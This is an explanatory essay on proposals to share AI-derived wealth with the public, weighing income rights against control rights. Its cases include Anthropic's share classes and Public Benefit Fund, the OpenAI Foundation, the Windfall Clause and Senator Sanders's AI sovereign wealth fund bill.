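# Sharing AI wealth with the public without sharing political power

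## What does it mean to share wealth but not power?

Proposals to share the wealth from artificial intelligence would give the public part of what AI systems earn, as cash, shares or services. They differ in how much money they would move and how much say they would give the people who receive it. Suppose that Ana and Ben each get $10,000 a year from an AI company. Ana's money is a dividend that the board can cancel at any meeting, and she has no vote on who the directors are. The board that pays Ben could also stop, but he and the other recipients elect its directors and can vote them out.

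Wealth-sharing means giving people income, goods or assets that come from AI without much change in who makes decisions. Power-sharing means giving people a real part in decisions, or the means to resist the people who make them. Ana has a share of the wealth, while Ben has some wealth and some power.

### Why the question arises

Most people live mainly on wages. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to "capital" as profits, dividends, rents and interest (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the labour share in American business outside farming was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). AI is probably not the main reason for the fall so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon,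 said the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, 2026).

The larger shift would come if AI could do nearly all work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy that needs physical capital (machines, computers, robots) and thinking, which humans or AI can supply. They write the total supply of thinking, S, as

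S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where H is human cognitive work, β sets its weight, and ω measures how easily AI can stand in for people. If ω is below zero, people and AI need each other. Human work then stays scarce, and in the long run labour keeps a stable share of income however good AI becomes. If ω is above zero, AI can do every essential task alone, and the labour share falls towards zero as AI outgrows human work. The owners of AI software do not end up with the money either, at least in this model. Software can spread to whatever hardware exists, so computers and robots become the bottleneck, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100%.

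The real economy may not behave like this. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare capital to hammers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, and in the past, accumulating capital has similarly lowered its returns and raised wages. They expect this to stop once robots can replace the hands, but they think labour's share of income could even rise if some important work still needs people. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that, according to most estimates, firms do not substitute capital for labour very easily, but finds it plausible that AI will change this.

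A falling labour share doesn't have to mean lower pay either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages even as labour's share fell. But a higher average can leave some people worse off. In one simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), low-skilled households with little wealth consumed less after automation, even though total consumption rose by about 18%.

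So it matters a great deal who owns the capital, and at present few people own much of it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares.

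Redistribution could make up the difference, but it has to be funded. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that modern tax systems rely heavily on labour income, which may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* argues that people who came to need a basic income under extreme inequality would also have very little bargaining power to keep it adequate or stable.

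### Where the line runs

An early version of the distinction concerned states rather than citizens. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what the US government might offer other countries in return for cooperation on AI. It defines benefit-sharing as providing AI-derived benefits that do not significantly alter the power dynamics between giver and recipient, such as aid or monitored access to a model. Power-sharing provides benefits that significantly empower the recipient and so change those dynamics, such as offensive military technology, a veto over how the most advanced AI develops, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system).

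The post concedes that the line is blurry. Financial investment is a standard case of benefit-sharing, yet a very lucrative grant that the giver cannot revoke starts to look like power-sharing. The same reasoning applies to citizens. A household with a large guaranteed income can fund a newspaper, hire lawyers or back an opposition party, but if the board can withdraw that income at will, the household has a reason to keep quiet.

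The political scientists Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) define power sharing more strictly in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*. The ruler must share the spoils and also shift power in a way that gives the ruler more to lose by breaking the deal. They call a deal that shares only the spoils a "pure spoils transfer". Their clear example is oil-rich Arabian states such as Saudi Arabia, where citizens get well-paid public jobs in exchange for not organising politically.

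The two definitions usually give the same answer, but not always. A one-off gift of $10 million clearly strengthens the recipient, but it involves no promise that the giver could later break. A small pension protected by a strong court is difficult to cancel, but it barely changes who runs the country. It therefore helps to specify what the recipient has power over.

A recipient may have power over the firm, which is a say in who sits on the board, what the company builds and who may use it. Power over the state is a say in laws, taxes and the police. Power over the payment is a say only in how much arrives and whether anyone can stop it. People can have any one of these without the others. Ben can remove directors, but under a dictatorship the government could seize Ben's shares. Voters in a democracy that taxes AI companies to fund a cash payment have power over the state, and through it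 over the payment, but no seat inside the companies. Someone with an unbreakable annuity contract has a secure payment but no say in the firm or the state.

### Income rights and control rights

Company shares usually combine an income right with a control right. An income right is the right to receive money from an asset, such as a dividend. A control right is the right to decide how to use the asset, which for a shareholder mostly means voting for the board. Governments and companies can give people income rights and keep the control rights, and the payments will look the same to recipients as if they had both.

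Suppose an economy has 100 people, and one of them owns a robot company that makes $10 million a year in profit. The government could tax half the profit and split it equally. Everyone would receive $50,000, leaving the owner with $5.05 million. Alternatively, the government could take half the shares and split those equally. Everyone else would hold 0.5% of the company and receive $50,000 in dividends, while the original owner would hold 50.5% and still receive $5.05 million.

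Growiec and colleagues also find in their model that a capital tax funding equal cash transfers can spread income as widely as an equal distribution of shares, while a narrow group still owns the capital. As the tax rate approaches 100%, incomes become equal, but ownership stays as concentrated as before. They suspect that the difference in ownership would eventually affect incomes too, because owners under the tax have reasons to evade it, move capital abroad, and lobby for transfers that grow more slowly than profits.

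The arithmetic also poses a problem for supporters of shared ownership. After half the shares have changed hands, the original owner still has 50.5% of the votes, enough to win every ordinary board election. The other 99 people have formal control rights but can't outvote the owner, even if they all vote together.

### A scale of control

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Both work at Epoch AI, a research group, and by AGI they mean AI advanced enough, with robotics, to take over many people's jobs. Their scale runs from least control to most:

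- Philanthropy, in which the owners of the robots give money away because each values the others' cooperation and giving is a condition of it. Citizens control nothing. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this.
- Universal basic income (UBI), which is regular cash paid to everyone without conditions. Citizens influence the capital only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in their territory.
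- A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned pool of investments. The state can now act as a shareholder as well as a lawmaker, and it keeps its votes and dividends if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services.
- Universal basic capital (UBC), which gives each person income-producing assets, such as shares, to own individually. People can vote their shares and collect their dividends without the state in between.

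Beyond UBC they imagine adding kill switches, with which citizens could shut down machines they own.

Cash can turn into control, since people could spend a UBI on voting shares. Trammell and Ho consider this option seriously, but give several reasons why people might buy too few shares. Some would save too little or invest badly, and small investors often cannot buy into private companies. Widespread ownership also makes it harder for the wealthiest to use their capital to dominate everyone else, but because the whole public shares this benefit, no individual buyer has much reason to pay for it.

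Delilah Rothenberg, who runs the advocacy group Predistribution Initiative, argues in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* that UBI, a UBC fund and a centralised sovereign wealth fund each leave concentrated power unchecked. Rothenberg also objects that households would neither hold assets directly nor take part in governance. This seems right about UBI and about a pooled fund that only sends out payments. It is less convincing against UBC as Trammell and Ho define it, because people hold the shares themselves, although their votes may still have little effect if the old owners keep a majority.

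### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI company gives every citizen a non-voting share. Holders own a right to income but gain no control over the firm. They have slightly more power over the payment than Ana, however. The board can skip a dividend, but it would normally have to skip it for everyone holding the same class of share. Holders who expect trouble can also sell their shares, exchanging an uncertain income for a sum the company cannot take back.

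But a UBC scheme would probably forbid the sale. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. That is a good reason for a ban, but it removes the holder's only exit. A non-voting share that nobody may sell is very close to Ana's dividend, and belongs with wealth-sharing.

A fund under an elected government is harder to place on the scale. Suppose it owns 30% of an AI company. Citizens hold no shares and cast no votes at the annual meeting, so the fund ranks below UBC. Yet Trammell and Ho allow that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might in some ways give citizens more control than UBC would. A fund manager can vote the whole 30% at once, whereas if 200 million people each held a small part of it, someone would have to persuade tens of millions of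 them to vote together before the board had much to fear.

A public fund with a 30% stake in a company gives the public power over the firm only if the fund holds voting shares, uses its votes, and answers to people whom voters can remove. If its managers stay passive, voters can still influence the payment through parliament, but the other shareholders decide what the company does. The arrangement also depends on the state remaining democratic. If elections became a formality, whoever had captured the government would control the fund's stake.

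Free access to AI is a different sort of gift, since the recipient gets a capability and may get no money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists access to AI systems, resources such as computing power, and a share of financial proceeds as things countries could receive. Companies often describe wide access as "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of the word: wider use, participation in development, distribution of profits, and influence over governance. Only influence over governance gives people a say in how others build and use the technology. Seger and colleagues would prefer to call plain availability "broad accessibility".

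Still, access to AI can give people some power. Seger and colleagues note that a chatbot can help people with little education to write formal complaints, and a capable enough system might help them organise, investigate or sue. But the provider still controls their access. michel lists several options for a government sharing AI, including offering an older model, filtering its answers, monitoring its use, slowing it down and cutting it off at any time. A company could do the same to its users, including those organising against it.

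Someone who has a copy of a model and rents computers to run it no longer depends on the developer's permission, but does depend on the owner of the computers. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. About a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount, someone leaked them onto the public internet, and nobody could then retrieve them. michel accordingly treats unmonitored access to the most powerful American models as power-sharing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that users of openly released models don't have to pay the developer a share of their profits, but that a lack of computing power and money limits how far they can compete with large labs.

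## How can an AI developer give away profits and keep control?

A company can separate income rights from control rights by issuing shares that carry only one of the two. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, did this when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic sold nearly all of the 980 million shares on offer, at $83 each, and some existing shareholders sold the rest, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The buyers own part of any future profits, but Anthropic's seven co-founders can outvote them on general matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, without a general vote attached.

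### Who holds which rights at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes their main terms from the final prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also covers the employee class.

| Class | Main holders | Income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A holders |
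| F | A company made up of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides most other shareholder business. Founders usually lose voting power as their company issues new shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that the single Class F share prevents this by keeping 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares exist. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the co-founders direct this share by majority, so any four of them can cast the whole 50.1%.

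The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, their combined holding after the listing is about 1.68 billion shares, including some options, or roughly 13% of the 13.2 billion outstanding. Each founder's own shares carry another 1.6% of the general vote, so together with Class F the seven have about 61% of the votes and 13% of the stock.

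They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. If all seven keep the pledge, they will own about 2.5% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. A donor can sometimes keep the votes on donated shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants.

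Amazon and Google, by contrast, own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock but have no general vote on their Class N shares, Zinner reports. They still have some power. Several of Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that govern when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that having these rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

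### The trust that elects the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could elect one of five directors in 2023 and was due to elect three eventually. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says trust appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

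The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to elect directors who were willing to do so. It has a majority of four board seats out of seven, but one of the four needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

According to thezvi, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Employees take part through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity. Employees who pledge more therefore get more votes on the matters that Class E covers.

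Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trust may act for the public, but the public cannot replace trustees who fail to do so. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has not published the documents that govern the trust.

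The founders' control will end eventually. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Outside shareholders would then need more than one annual election to replace every director they elect. thezvi expects the trust to run the company at that point.

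### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026, about a month before the listing. It planned to commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and the board could choose to add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that the fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than a nonprofit.

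The legal form matters because an owner normally controls a company it wholly owns. Whoever runs Anthropic will also decide whom the fund pays, unless Anthropic gives that decision to someone else. The shares also stay within the Anthropic group while the fund holds them. People outside the group receive something only when the fund sells shares and spends the proceeds, passes on dividends, or gives shares away.

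Anthropic has said little about who those people would be. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which mentions large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". The announcement lists AI's effects on jobs as one possible focus. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to work on those effects, and said that "bolder approaches may be needed".

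Anthropic ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations, but it can still lobby with its other money. According to The Business Times, the company had recently presented US lawmakers with its own draft bill on AI safety.

When Anthropic announced the fund, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that the company would say more in the coming months about the fund's governance, its structure and the values that would trigger additions. Some of this has since become clearer. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarising TechCrunch's reporting, says that the fund received nearly 850 million shares and that the baseline is the listing price of $83. The first addition could therefore come at about $124.50 a share, though the board can decline to make it.

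The fund is one of several pledges. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, counting the founders' promises and a scheme for employees. Under that scheme, employees pledge shares to charities they choose, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, or one for each pledged by newer staff. UA.News puts the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's matching shares at about $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good.

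### How much is 5% per person?

The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Five per cent of that is $87.5 billion. Split equally among about 342 million US residents, it would be a one-time payment of about $256 each, though Anthropic has not promised to divide the money among Americans.

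A fund meant to last could pay out 5% of its value each year, which would be about $4.4 billion, or just under $13 per person.

The $1.75 trillion includes employee options and shares set aside for future grants, so the stake's exact value depends on which shares one counts. Valuing the fund's reported 850 million shares at about $95 each gives a similar figure of around $80 billion, or $235 per resident.

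Consider a fund that owns 5% of one company and pays out 5% of its value each year. For the fund to pay every US resident $10,000 a year, as in the example of Ana and Ben, the company would need to be worth about $1,370 trillion, nearly 800 times Anthropic's value after its first day. Additions to the fund would lower that figure, and other companies could contribute. Still, a pledge of this size can pay for a very large charity but cannot come close to replacing wages.

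Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, responded to the announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Musk himself signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, a non-binding commitment to give away most of one's fortune. The pledge does not specify AI shares or who would receive them.

Giving the shares to the public would stop Anthropic from redirecting the money and let people sell their shares or keep them. The recipients would also get votes, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when they pass to an unrelated owner. Each US resident would have about two and a half shares. The founders' percentages imply that about 7.5 billion Class A shares existed after the listing. The public's 850 million would therefore be about a tenth of the enlarged class and carry about 5% of the general vote, and the founders would still win every general vote.

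### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts both wealth and formal control in a nonprofit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. The foundation also got a warrant, a right to acquire more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. New share issues can dilute the foundation's stake but not its power over the board, because special rights let it appoint and remove all the company's directors.

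The foundation said it would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Its early grants were much smaller, with about $40 million announced in December 2025 for roughly 200 American nonprofits. These gifts are separate from OpenAI's proposals for a national fund and a 5% government stake.

Formally, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's fund, which has a smaller stake and no vote. A nonprofit also has legal duties to its charitable purpose, which state attorneys general can enforce. But the public does not elect the foundation's directors, and at the restructuring the foundation and the company had almost the same board members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

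Formal control may also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed the board to reverse the decision. Altman returned after five days, and two of the three remaining directors behind the dismissal resigned. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company depended on the investors and staff who objected.

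Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. His assurance is hard to accept fully, because Anthropic's employees also own equity and could threaten to leave, and the company relies on suppliers for its computing power.

### The Windfall Clause

An older proposal would have left companies less discretion over how much to give. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) suggested that AI developers sign a binding agreement to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Firms would sign early, while such profits were still unlikely for any one of them and the expected cost of signing was therefore low.

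Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with brackets set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

Suppose world product is $100 trillion and a firm makes $2 trillion in profit. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. In total it owes $209 billion, or about 10.5% of its profit.

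No major AI developer is known to have signed. Anthropic would have owed nothing under the schedule so far. thezvi puts its revenue for the year to September 2026 at $35 billion, which would be below the first threshold even if all of it were profit.

By contrast, the price of pledged shares includes investors' expectations of future profits, so Anthropic's fund can be worth $80 billion before the company has earned anything like that. But the clause would give more in the extreme cases its designers worried about. In the example, a fund that still had 5% of the firm would have a claim on $100 billion of the $2 trillion, less than half what the clause would require. The fund would receive cash only if it sold shares or the firm paid a dividend.

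### Should control be insulated?

Anthropic argues that without its structure, investors could punish it for being careful. It warns them that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts the share price in the near term. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the interests of people it affects alongside those of shareholders. That duty would be harder to act on if shareholders could replace the whole board after a bad year.

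Ordinary shareholder control would not give power to the public either. If every Anthropic share carried an equal vote, Amazon and Google would together have 28% of the votes, and most people would have none. Someone who worries about large technology companies controlling AI might reasonably prefer control by the founders and the trust.

But insulation also protects managers who ignore safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had raised the issue at its annual meetings for years, asking for more caution. Meta resisted, and they could not outvote its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes.

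A founder with 50.1% of the votes is insulated from shareholders but still faces pressure to keep up with rivals. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not act alone to slow the development of advanced AI, and that it will lose to competitors unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

The argument for insulated control is about developing AI safely, and it does not justify letting the same people choose who receives the money. Anthropic could keep its founder share and its trust while handing the 5% to an outside body with elected trustees, or dividing it equally among the public. Its plan for a wholly owned fund would let it favour displaced workers one year and medical research the next. Either might be a good use of the money, but neither the workers nor the researchers could require Anthropic to fund them.

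The personal pledges may also take a long time to produce anything. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and said that anything above that would go to its nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced such limits with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit its 26% stake. This may be a better deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI does only moderately well, but it is a much worse one if OpenAI ever makes the enormous profits it designed the limit for.

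## Would a government AI fund give the public money, a say, or both?

A company that runs its own public-benefit fund decides who gets the money. A government could make that decision instead if it held the shares itself, and several American proposals from 2026 call for this. Only one, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, would clearly bring votes as well as money. Sanders expects it to pay about $1,000 a year per person, but many of the companies could not yet fund that. Seven commissioners, whom the president could probably dismiss, would hold the votes. A rival plan for the government to hold 5% of each leading developer would pay roughly $100 a year per person, and nobody has published its voting terms.

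### The proposals

Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the main passage of OpenAI's April proposal, which describes a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to decide where the first assets would come from. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" on its web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

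Gardels adds that Sam Altman has elsewhere suggested a way to fill such a fund. Each year, companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If they issued new shares for this and the fund sold none, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

By summer, the discussion had moved to a single transfer of equity. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading developer to give 5% of its equity to a US fund. President Donald Trump had already said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The article also reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie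 Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported a public stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash.

Sanders released a full bill on June 18. The US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers businesses that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund at $7 trillion, based on valuations at the time. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while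 Republicans controlled Congress.

The Trump administration already owns shares in dozens of companies. By late October 2026 it had announced 43 deals for shares or warrants, at a cost of around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The terms vary widely. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth roughly $41 billion by October, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has a right to income but not much control. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters but pays no dividends.

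These purchases are separate from the national fund that Trump ordered two departments to plan in February 2025. The departments had 90 days, but Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI or Wealth* (2026) reports that no details were public by June 2026.

| Plan | Source of assets | Size | Payout | Votes | Who appoints the managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
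| OpenAI's April paper | Left open | Left open | Returns could go directly to citizens | Not specified | Not specified |
| 5% stakes | Shares that developers give | 5% of each leading developer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders's bill | A tax that companies pay in new shares | 50% of each company, about $7 trillion | 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves | Half of every voting class | The president, from lists by leaders in Congress, with Senate consent |
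| Existing federal stakes | Mostly purchases | About $30 billion spent | No set payment to the public | Differ by deal | Several departments make deals; no chief investment officer |

As of early December 2026, none of the three new plans appears to have become law or a signed deal. In October, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reported that the companies had not yet decided how their proposals would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

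In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would acquire its assets through trade. It would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company. For example, data centres in Britain need electricity, and the grid has offered some firms connection dates as late as 2033. A government that can offer an earlier date could ask for shares in return. Byrne hopes this would also reduce opposition to AI, citing a King's College London poll in which only 7% of the British public expected society to share the benefits fairly.

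### How much would each person get?

Sanders's fund would start with about $7 trillion. Five per cent of that each year is $350 billion, or about $1,023 for each of 342 million US residents.

If the same companies gave 5% of their shares instead of 50%, the fund would hold $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each resident about $102. But Sanders's figure includes chipmakers and data-centre businesses, so stakes in the leading developers alone would pay out less. If only OpenAI took part and was worth $1 trillion, each resident would get about $7 a year.

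Prospect puts American workers' 2024 earnings at almost $12 trillion. Sanders's yearly payout would be about 3% of that. To pay every resident the $10,000 that Ana and Ben receive, his fund would have to grow nearly tenfold, to about $68 trillion.

Even the $1,000 depends on Congress. The bill would authorise lawmakers to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, but they would still have to pass the spending. They could use the money for direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment, so they could spend it all on hospitals and send no cheques. Fortune (2026) similarly argues that owning shares would not by itself make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, since policymakers would have to agree on how to use the income.

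A bigger problem is where the cash would come from. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects company dividends to cover the payments, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. A 5% payout on the fund's half of the company would require about $44 billion a year in dividends. Other shareholders would normally receive the same dividend per share, so Anthropic would have to pay out about $87.5 billion in all, compared with revenue of about $35 billion for the year to September 2026.

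The work of two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, led to the bill. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* suggests that a public fund could regularly sell some shares or help the government borrow. Selling would raise cash from companies that pay no dividends, but the bill rules out any payout that requires a sale. If dividends fell short, Congress would have to borrow, raise other taxes or pay people less.

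Sanders's office also says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the shares lost half their value, the yearly payment would fall to about $510, and people who had come to rely on the full amount would notice the difference.

### Who would cast the votes?

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the op-ed announcing his plan, Sanders said that the government could use its shares and board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". The bill would take half of every class of share, so founders could not protect their votes by keeping them in a special class. At Anthropic, the fund would presumably get half the votes of the founders' Class F and the trust's Class T, along with half of the ordinary shares.

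With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority, but it would need support from at least one other shareholder to pass one. For example, it could stop a merger but might struggle to make the company adopt a new safety policy.

The seven commissioners would have to manage the fund for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. The directors they put on company boards could pursue these goals at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

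One clause might greatly weaken the commission's power over safety. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. If it wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's separated AI business all to delay a dangerous type of model, voting for the same delay at all three might break this rule. If it voted for a delay at only one, the other two could go ahead and take that company's customers. Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill might allow this only one company at a time.

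Residents would also be several steps from any decision, whereas Ben elects his company's board directly. They would vote for a president and members of Congress. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for four seats on the commission, and the Speaker of the House would list candidates for the other three. The president would choose from those lists, and the Senate would confirm the choices. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The commissioners would then pick company directors.

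The bill would give commissioners five-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders released it, the Supreme Court struck down an identically worded limit on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents fire, without giving a reason, members of agencies that exercise executive power.

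The Court did not rule on Sanders's commission, which has not been created. Supporters of the commission could argue that voting the fund's shares differs from the FTC's work, which includes making rules and bringing lawsuits for the government. The Court also seems to have left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as modelled on the Fed. But the commission would sit inside the Treasury and control half of a major industry, so it would be hard to argue that it has no executive power. If the Court rejected these arguments, a president could dismiss any commissioner who refused to vote as instructed.

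Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 planned for a large reserve built up from payroll taxes, and policymakers debated investing it in company shares and bonds. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, worried that this would give Washington too much power over business. Some supporters of the New Deal shared his worry. Congress allowed the reserve to hold only special Treasury securities, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan to build a large reserve.

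Vandenberg would have more reason to worry about Sanders's fund, because its managers would be instructed to use their votes for public goals. A president who controlled the managers could demand safer products, but could also press companies to help the president's allies or punish critics. Although voters can remove a president and can't remove Anthropic's founders, they get only one vote every four years on everything a president does, and the winner would gain power over every large AI company at once.

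Some countries have kept politicians further from the management of public funds. The Hoover essay praises Canada's pension investment board, whose directors are chosen through an independent process and appoint the managers. Changing the board's governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Copying this in the United States would be harder after *Slaughter*, at least if a court decided that managing the fund was executive work.

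### Would the government go easy on companies it owned?

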